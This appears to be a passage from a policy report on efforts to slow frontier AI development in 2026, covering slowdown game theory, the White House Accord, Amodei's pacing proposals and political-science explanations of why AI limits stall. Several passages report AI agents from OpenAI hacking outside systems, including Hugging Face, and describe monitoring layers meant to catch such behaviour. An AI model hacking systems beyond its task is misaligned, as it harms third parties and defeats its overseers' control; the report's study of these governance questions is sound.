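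Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the call may be sincere but argues that slowing down would also help frontier developers strategically by giving them time to reduce the "overhangs" that rapid advances create. One plausible example is a model with abilities that customers haven't yet learned to use. A company in that position gives up less by slowing down than it appears to. Mixed motives are a reason to want outside checks on a slowdown, but they don't show that slowing down is a bad idea.

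### Why no company wants to slow alone

Sacks had a point, since no law stopped Anthropic from slowing down. But a developer that slows alone may lose customers, staff and investors to one that doesn't, and the world may be no safer. Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race, and score the results as follows. (The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.)

| | Company B slows | Company B races |
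|---|---|---|
| Company A slows | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| Company A races | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

As in Landemore and Tang's stag hunt, both companies prefer slowing together to any other result. But if company A expects company B to race, A should race too, because a payoff of 2 is better than 0.

How far A has to trust B depends on the scores. Let p be the probability A assigns to B slowing down. Slowing gives A an average of 4p, and racing gives it 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing is better when 4p > 2 + p, so p must be above two-thirds. If slowing alone were ruinous and scored −6 instead of 0, p would have to be above about 89%.

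Adding more companies makes this harder. Suppose five developers are racing, and slowing helps only if all of them do it. If one developer thinks each of the other four is 90% likely to slow down, independently of the rest, it should estimate a 0.9⁴, or about 66%, chance that all four will. That is just short of two-thirds, so it should race. In September at least one large developer, Meta, openly opposed the idea.

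Verification gives A better grounds for believing that B has slowed down. It also lets A speed up again soon after B cheats, so A loses less by slowing alone. If quick detection raised A's score for slowing alone from 0 to 1.5, A would need to be only one-third sure that B would slow down too.

Evaluators have begun to get the access they were promised. In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for six people from METR, which had helped to investigate the Hugging Face hack. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) followed in November with four organisations, including METR, each working within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication. These terms look better than the limits OpenAI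 set on the Hugging Face investigation. A rival American company might well believe what METR reports. China's government has less reason to believe it, which is why Landemore and Tang wanted a witness independent of the developers.

Even developers who trust each other completely may be afraid to agree to hold back better models, because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and such an agreement could look like a violation. According to Stanciuc, Amodei asked Washington for a waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety. A broad waiver would be dangerous, because companies that can lawfully agree to delay products might also find ways to keep prices high. A narrow waiver could cover agreements on safety tests and training schedules but exclude agreements on prices and customers.

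Neither measure is enough if a company would rather win than have both slow down. If the score for racing while the other slows rises from 3 to 5, racing becomes the better choice whatever the other company does. Evaluators would expose cheating, but companies would still have a reason to cheat unless the penalty was larger than the 1-point gain. The executives who supported Amodei said they would prefer to slow down if others did too. Trump's remark about winning describes a preference for winning, but between countries. Some developers may share that preference, given how much investors would pay for a clear winner.

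### The hotline and the White House Accord

Thirteen days after citing China as a reason not to slow AI development, Trump's government reached a small agreement with China. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) reports that after Xi Jinping's three-day visit to Washington in late September, both governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they also planned talks on AI's risks and benefits, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said would be held by November.

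A hotline could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. It wouldn't limit AI development or let either country inspect the other's data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in 1963 but didn't sign their first treaty limiting strategic nuclear arms until 1972. A similar nine-year delay would be far too long for people who expect the danger from AI within a year.

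On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Under the Accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

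- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including the risk that it will hack systems in unintended ways.
- A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

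The design resembles how large companies check their accounts, and it addresses a real weakness. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report from the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that received such warnings directly might have acted on them, though OpenAI's board already had a safety committee with the power to halt a release.

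The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg used the signing to stress the need for public confidence in the technology. He could accept the Accord without changing his position on a slowdown, because none of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI.

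Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as the companies finally accepting responsibility. The White House's SI Force later set a deadline for hiring outside auditors, so the Accord may have had some practical effect. Campaigners wanted much more. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that a new movement called Team Human was demanding an international agreement to slow AI down.

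### The second essay and the training delay

By November, "pacing" still had no agreed meaning. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warned that this vagueness let opponents attack proposals nobody had made and let supporters promise benefits that might never arrive. He thought governments would probably try to pace AI before long anyway, and would use a flawed method if nobody had prepared a better one.

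Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, was more specific. By then he had a more receptive audience, because Democrats were about to take control of Congress and their leaders had joined the calls for a law, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. His five principles for legislation, with details that Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes from the essay, are:

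1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test every frontier model.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer has to give them roughly employee-like access.
4. **A speed limit.** A developer has to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
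5. **Pacing.** Developers can't train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

The government could block both public releases and internal use, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. That goes beyond Amodei's June proposal, which focused on testing and on blocking releases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes two further conditions: states should mostly stay free to pass stricter laws, and companies that follow the federal rules should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

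Amodei also revealed in the essay that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment work, and that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on improving later ones.

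Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated how these measures would affect when more powerful AI arrives. The figures are the middle of a wide range of possible outcomes.

| Measure | Status | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Anthropic has done it | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait, continued for years if necessary | Anthropic is trying it | About 2 weeks for fully automated AI research; 4 weeks for automating nearly all white-collar work |
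| 60–90 day wait from January 2027 | Amodei proposes it for a law | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months respectively |

A 14-day waiting period could matter more than a six-week delay because the delay happened only once and Anthropic's researchers kept working during it. The waiting period applies to every new model, and it slows the process by which each model speeds up work on the next. Suppose a new model would make research 1.5 times as fast. In 14 days, researchers using the old model do work that would take a little over 9 days with the new one, so they lose nearly 5 days. After three such models, they are two weeks behind.

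Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. Amodei hopes an extra year or two would help a great deal, but Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years. Because that is far longer than America's lead over China, he thinks a slowdown by American companies alone can't be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build the technology first. The case for a pause depends heavily on whether China would respond by negotiating or by catching up, and a single round of planned talks is very little evidence either way.

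### Share sales and new models

Anthropic went public on 19 November. It sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Basu reports that its leaked prospectus had described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would postpone its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Meanwhile, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

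A company can raise money and still call for everyone to slow down together, because safety research and secure data centres are expensive too. But investors who pay such prices expect fast growth. Anthropic now has public shareholders who may object to the next delay, and OpenAI's private investors will also want a return. Karpf's criticism is therefore fair as a warning about incentives, even if delaying the listing would not itself have made any model safer.

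Mowshowitz makes a related objection to Anthropic's strategy. Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts good safety practices and its rivals copy them to compete for staff and customers. Amodei concedes that this works best when the company is in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. But he also says it works to some extent when the company is behind, so Mowshowitz sees no need for Anthropic to race for first place.

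The companies kept releasing models throughout the debate. Meta introduced Muse Wonder in October, and Anthropic and OpenAI followed in November with Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was Google's fourth new model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The models improved quickly too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of a set of real freelance projects to a professional standard, about twice the share that Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra completed.

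Progress had not measurably slowed by early December, but the autumn's releases are a poor test of the promises made in September because developers had probably begun most of the work on those models before Amodei published his essay. A real slowdown would show up in the models of 2027, though shortages of chips or money could also cause one.

### Which promises bind anyone

| Commitment | Who made it | Who can enforce it |
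|---|---|---|
| Pause development at "critical" risk | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also judges whether a model has reached that level |
| Access for embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Mainly the companies, though evaluators can publish what they find |
| Four layers of control | Six companies, in the Accord | Nobody, under the Accord itself |
| 14-day waiting period | Anthropic | Anthropic |
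| Channel for AI incidents | The US and Chinese governments | Neither can compel the other |

California's SB 53 provides a limited way to enforce some of these promises. If Anthropic wrote the waiting period into its published safety framework, the state could seek a fine for a violation, but Anthropic could later remove the waiting period. None of the stronger bills before Congress has passed.

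Some campaigners went to court instead. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the executives' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. A court order would bind the companies, unlike the Accord, and would be far stricter than anything Amodei or Altman asked for. Developers outside the case, including those in China, could continue.

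## When restrictions become unpopular, and why popular ones stall

In polls of the general public, most people have favoured limits on AI. The objections have come from users, companies or officeholders, depending on the case.

| Limit | Who decided | What affected people wanted, and the evidence | What it cost, and whom | Developers' commercial plans | What changed | Unpopular with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
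| Routing of sensitive ChatGPT conversations | OpenAI | Committed GPT-4o users wanted it stopped, judging by their posts | Users lost the model they had chosen, often needlessly | Keep subscribers and avoid lawsuits | Routing stayed; OpenAI promised adults fewer restrictions | Some users |
| Withholding Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Excluded security workers wanted access, judging by complaints | Defenders waited up to six months; Anthropic gave up early sales | Sell the model once safeguards and capacity allowed | The public got a safeguarded version after nine weeks | Excluded and blocked users |
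| California's SB 1047 | Governor Newsom, by veto | 28% to 70% of Californians supported it, depending on the poll | Large developers would have paid for audits and risked delays | Release new models every few months | Milder state laws followed | Much of the industry, and the governor |
| EU rules on high-risk AI | EU legislators | 80% of Europeans wanted careful regulation, in an official survey | Makers of these systems would have paid to comply | Sell in Europe without waiting for technical standards | The rules will start a year or more late | European companies and many officeholders |
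| Local limits on data centres | Voters, councils and some states | 61% of Americans opposed a centre nearby; 40 of 41 local votes went against the industry | Developers lost sites and time | Add computing power quickly | Some projects stopped or moved | Developers |
| A coordinated slowdown | President Trump, who refused, and the companies | 64% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast | Everyone would wait longer for products and cures | Meet investors' hopes for growth | Anthropic delayed one training run | The president and part of the industry |

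Public support did not reliably predict which limits survived. Routing survived the protests against it, while a veto, a postponement and a president's refusal blocked or delayed limits that most people seemed to want. Only the limits on data centres were both popular and successful. Political scientists have several explanations for such gaps between opinion and policy, and four are worth testing on these cases.

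### Concentrated costs and diffuse benefits

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have a little at stake. In an invented example, an audit rule costs five developers $40 million each a year, and the reduction in risk is worth $10 a year to each of 100 million adults. The rule costs $200 million a year and is worth $1 billion. But each developer has reason to spend millions fighting it, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to support it for $10, especially as they would benefit even if they did nothing.

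*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI law, where a new rule matters a great deal to companies but only a little to each voter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that companies lobby against costs that appear in their accounts, while nobody lobbies for benefits that appear in no one's accounts. The delay of the EU's high-risk rules fits this well. Companies could estimate their compliance costs, but a job applicant could hardly know that biased software might reject her in 2027.

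The political scientist James Q. Wilson pointed out that benefits can be concentrated too. He argued that a law that burdens a few people and helps many needs a "policy entrepreneur", someone who stirs up public feeling, often after a scandal or disaster. Scott Wiener played that role for SB 1047, but he had no disaster to point to. Two years later, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, Newsom's advisers recommended much of what Newsom had vetoed. Data centres are different because the people near a proposed site also have a lot at stake, and many already know one another.

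GPT-4o's heavy users had a great deal at stake and organised well, but they couldn't stop the routing. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) argues that users in general have a stake in how AI companies behave but no leverage over them, and that the companies, which do have leverage, have no interest in restraining themselves if it limits their profits. The claim about users fits the routing dispute, but the claim about companies is too strong, since Anthropic held back Mythos Preview at some disadvantage to itself.

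Olson's argument also doesn't easily explain why some companies ask for regulation. The economist George Stigler proposed in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites some evidence from the EU's data protection law, which reduced technology firms' profits by about 2.1% without reducing their sales, and hurt smaller firms most. A large developer might accept that cost if its rivals suffered more. This could explain part of OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for federal rules, though it doesn't show that the rules would be bad.

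Other organised groups might also want limits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that licensed professionals would lobby a powerful regulator, and could ask it to require one of them to review any AI work that competes with their own. Such a rule might improve safety in medicine, but it would also protect doctors' incomes. The result could be many restrictions that help a profession and few that address catastrophic risks.

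The 2026 midterms partly test Olson's theory, which suggests that the industry should outspend groups claiming to speak for the public. By Gage's count those groups spent more, but much of their money came from Anthropic, so concentrated interests were funding both sides.

Spending also achieved little in close races. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted 12 competitive races where cryptocurrency or AI groups had spent money and a winner had been called by the morning after the vote. The groups' side lost nine of them, and $74.7 million of their money went to the losing side and $28.3 million to the winning side. The groups could still advertise a long list of winners because, as White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, they also backed candidates who "were always going to win". The national swing to the Democrats accounts for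 some of the losses.

Money and organisation probably work best when few voters are paying attention. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper calls this "quiet politics". The EU's delay and the late amendments to California's SB 53 were both fairly quiet. By the end of the American campaign, AI was no longer a quiet issue, and Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that AI groups facing a bipartisan backlash were changing tactics.

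### Prevention earns little credit

When a safety limit works, voters don't see the harm it prevented, so they may not reward the politician who imposed it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this idea on natural disasters. They combined county results from the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control.

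They then checked whether the president's party did better in a county when the government had spent more there over the previous three years. Comparing each county with itself over time removed lasting differences between places, and adjusting for each election removed national swings. They measured spending as ln(dollars per person + 1), and the coefficient on relief was 0.454. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of 0.454 × ln(11/2), or about 0.77 percentage points of the vote. The estimate for preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

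Preparedness was nevertheless an excellent investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 over the longer run. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief. (The $15 is an average for projects that the government chose to fund. Those were probably the most urgent, so an extra dollar would have achieved somewhat less.)

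Voters may have been responding to cash more than to relief in general. When Healy and Malhotra separated payments to individuals from relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris, they found that only the payments won votes. This is discouraging for AI safety, because the benefits of a safer model are shared by the public rather than paid to individuals.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters don't value prevention. In their 2021 opt-in survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief and 20% wanted the opposite. The preference persisted after people considered arguments for both. Ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed about as often as other measures.

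Both studies could be right. Gilens and colleagues told people what a hypothetical governor had spent on prevention, but real voters seldom hear about such spending. They are more likely to hear about relief because it follows a disaster already in the news. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters may have failed to reward preparedness because they knew too little about it, rather than because they didn't care. If so, politicians could earn credit for an AI safety law by publicising what it prevents, though they would need evidence that it prevented something.

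That evidence is hard to get for AI. Nobody could identify a person whom Newsom's veto of SB 1047 had hurt or whom the bill would have saved. Restraint can look foolish if nothing goes wrong, as it did with GPT-2 and with Cambridge's rules on recombinant DNA. Harm that has already happened is much more persuasive, as the first lawsuit over a ChatGPT user's suicide and the Chernobyl accident showed.

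The theory doesn't fit the limits on data centres, which were also preventive. Residents could picture the building and the electricity bill, so they knew what they were avoiding without having to see a disaster first.

### Unequal influence

Gilens had earlier challenged the idea that American policy follows the average voter. In 2014 he and Benjamin Page published a study of 1,779 survey questions about proposed federal policies, asked between 1981 and 2002. For each question they estimated support at different income levels, using the 90th percentile to represent the affluent, and recorded whether the government adopted the policy within four years. Once they accounted for the views of the affluent and of organised interest groups, the views of people on middle incomes had almost no independent effect on whether a policy was adopted.

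Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalyzed the same data in *When do the Rich Win?* and found that majorities of the rich and the middle class took the same side on 1,594 of the 1,779 policies, or 89.6%. The rich got their way on 98 of the remaining 185, or 53%, and the middle class on 87. That difference could easily be due to chance.

The two studies can reach such different conclusions because the two groups' levels of support are almost perfectly correlated (0.94), which makes it hard to tell which group policymakers are responding to. Gilens and Page used small differences in how strongly each group supported a policy. Branham and colleagues counted only cases where the majorities were on opposite sides, which makes the result easier to understand but throws away information.

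When the two groups disagreed, the rich had some advantage. The government adopted 37% of the policies that only the rich favoured and 26% of those that only the middle class favoured. Enns argues in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that even where support differs, policy ends up about where it would if politicians listened only to the middle class. Persson and Sundell (2023) report in *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* that a later reanalysis by Bowman supports Gilens and Page instead. Their own study of about 3,000 policy proposals in 30 European countries found a fairly small advantage for the rich, and no systematic evidence that it depended on economic inequality, campaign finance rules, union membership or turnout.

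This theory explains the AI cases poorly if "unequal influence" means the affluent get what they want. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey, support for regulating AI rose with income and education. Their elite group put less weight on safety than others did, but still preferred safety to innovation. A government that listened only to the top tenth would therefore have good reason to regulate AI.

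The people who pay for AI campaigns are far richer than a household at the 90th percentile. According to Gage, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to an AI campaign network. Surveys include too few people like them to measure their influence. Gilens and Page's result on organised business interests better fits what happened to SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, but it adds little to Olson's explanation.

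Any policy is hard to change. In their data, even when 80% of the public favoured a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. Many popular AI bills would therefore stall even if no company opposed them, particularly in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. But this bias towards existing policy should also have protected the EU's high-risk rules, which were already law, and the EU took only about eight months to pass a new law postponing them.

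### The public as a thermostat

The explanations so far treat public demand for regulation as fixed. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien argued that demand depends on how much policy people already have, much as a thermostat calls for heat only until the room is warm enough. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, writes the public's demand for more policy, R, as the difference between the level it prefers, P*, and the level it has, P:

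R = P* − P

He tested the idea on US federal spending, measuring net demand as the percentage of people who said the government spent too little minus the percentage who said it spent too much. Between 1977 and 1991, each 1% increase in the defence budget reduced net demand for defence spending by 2.7 percentage points. A 1% increase in the total budget for five social programmes reduced net demand by only 0.18 points. People seemed to know roughly what was happening to social spending as a whole, but mostly didn't react to the budgets of individual programmes.

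The same reasoning applies to AI regulation. Suppose the strictness of the rules runs from 0 to 100 and is now at 20. Of every 100 people, 8 want a strictness of 0, 27 want 20, 30 want 40, 20 want 60 and 15 want 80. At present, 65 would say there is too little regulation and 8 would say too much, which matches what the Annenberg survey found in early 2026. The table shows what the same people would say after a moderate law or a strict one.

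| Strictness of the rules | Too little | About right | Too much | Net demand for more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (no new law) | 65 | 27 | 8 | +57 |
| 40 (moderate law) | 35 | 30 | 35 | 0 |
| 60 (strict law) | 15 | 20 | 65 | −50 |

The clear majority for more regulation disappears under the moderate law, and under the strict law a majority wants less, even though nobody's preference has changed. A politician who promised to "regulate AI" could win with 65% support, pass the strict law, and then find that 65% of voters thought it went too far.

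Demand for more regulation can fall while most people still want to keep the existing law. If each person votes for the level of regulation closer to their own ideal, the moderate law would survive a repeal vote by 65 to 35. Journalists who saw net demand fall from 57 to zero might wrongly report a backlash.

A limit is in more danger when people's preferences change. Suppose the moderate law delays a popular product, and everyone except those already at zero lowers their ideal by 20. Then 65 people would think there is too much regulation, and repeal would win 65 to 35. A disaster has the opposite effect. If everyone raised their ideal by 20 after an AI accident, net demand under the moderate law would return to +57.

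*Beyond the Thermostat* (Coggins, Stimson and colleagues, 2018) argues that the thermostatic model works only on issues where the parties regularly take opposite sides. Most people don't follow budgets, so they infer the direction of policy from which party holds the White House. Where the parties have no settled positions, people can't make that inference, and their demand doesn't respond to policy. Other changes in opinion come from social movements or major events and don't reverse when a new party takes over.

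AI regulation may be becoming a partisan issue. The parties differ only slightly in the Annenberg survey, so there is little reason yet to expect a strong thermostatic response. But if Democrats become known as the party of AI regulation, demand for it could fall as soon as a Democrat becomes president, before any law passes.

People also need to hear about a policy before they can react to it. Niskanen Center's *How does the public move right when policy moves left* describes research by Wlezien and Stuart Soroka, who found that television and newspapers give a good signal of where national policy is heading. SB 53 requires companies to publish documents that few voters will read, so it is unlikely to change public demand for regulation much. Most Americans still said there was too little regulation months after Newsom signed it, though they might have said the same if they had noticed the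 law and thought it too weak.

Public opinion responded more clearly to policy in the older cases. After Austria banned nuclear power, public opinion swung back towards it until Chernobyl changed people's preferences. Opposition to local data centres may follow a similar pattern, with people wanting fewer as developers build more. But opposition rose in 2026 even as some states were restricting construction, so something else probably contributed.

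### After a limit takes effect

Some limits lose support because people find out what they involve, including false alarms that don't come up in survey questions about safety. The GPT-4o users whose chats OpenAI rerouted, and the biologists whom Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked, may have supported "AI safety" both before and after. They were objecting to mistakes that a better safeguard would avoid, so a developer can partly fix the problem without giving up the limit.

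A limit can also gain defenders, as Cambridge's rules on recombinant DNA did when Biogen helped revive them. A law requiring outside audits of frontier models would similarly create auditors whose income depended on it, and a developer that had already paid to comply might want its rivals to pay too. Both groups would have the concentrated interest that Olson thought the general public lacked.

The EU gave companies two years to prepare for its high-risk rules, which was reasonable because compliance takes time, but it meant that people opposed the rules before anyone had benefited from them. Lawmakers could instead start with a small part of a law that produces visible results early, such as public incident reports. They could also schedule reviews to correct expensive mistakes, as long as a review doesn't automatically suspend the protection.

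### Rivalry and secret reasons

The four theories largely leave out competition between countries, which was central to President Trump's case against a slowdown. In these theories, a limit burdens companies or people at home, and its benefits don't depend on what another government does. But if the United States slowed down and China didn't, America might lose its lead while the danger fell very little. An official who believes this has a reason to reject a slowdown regardless of lobbyists or what voters remember.

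Rivalry also helps companies that oppose limits, because they can present their own losses as the nation's. The public may share some of this concern. Lundgren and Tallberg compare the lack of enthusiasm for international rules in the United States and China with trade and environmental politics, where people's opinions also reflect their country's competitive position. But rivalry explains the American government's resistance better than it explains public opinion, since Americans still put safety first.

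People can't judge whether a limit is worth its drawbacks if the reasons for it have to stay secret, and customers who lose access can't tell a real danger from an excuse. Anthropic couldn't publish every flaw that Mythos Preview had found without helping attackers, and the government gave no details of the security concern behind its order in June.

Anthropic's use of hashes shows that the public can eventually check reasons that are first kept secret. A government could show its evidence to evaluators with security clearances and set a date for publishing the rest. The public has to wait under both methods, and under the second it also has to trust the evaluators, but both give people a better basis for judgment than the June order did.

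### Which explanation fits which case

| Case | Best explanation | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT routing | Visible harm: OpenAI acted after a death and a lawsuit | Why Altman promised to relax restrictions weeks later, with lawsuits pending |
| Claude Mythos Preview | None | Why a company would limit its own product before any reported harm |
| SB 1047 | Concentrated costs, with no disaster to raise demand | Why Anthropic, which would have borne those costs, came close to endorsing it |
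| EU high-risk rules | Concentrated costs and little public attention | Why the duties on frontier developers, some of the world's richest companies, survived |
| Data centres | Concentrated benefits for residents | Why opposition rose so quickly in 2026 |
| Coordinated slowdown | Rivalry between countries | Why the heads of several leading companies asked for it |

Late technical standards help explain the EU puzzle. A plausible commercial explanation for the ChatGPT puzzle is that OpenAI wanted to keep adults who found the product too restrictive.

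The Mythos case and the companies' calls for a slowdown are harder to explain, because all four theories predict how governments respond to the public or to organised interests, not whether a developer will restrict itself. Anthropic may have feared liability, wanted good publicity, lacked computing power or believed its own warnings, and all four could be true at once. Its sale of a safeguarded version nine weeks later is consistent with each explanation. A better test of its motives would be whether it withheld a model that it considered dangerous and could not make safe, even though it had the capacity to serve the model and a competitor was already selling something similar.
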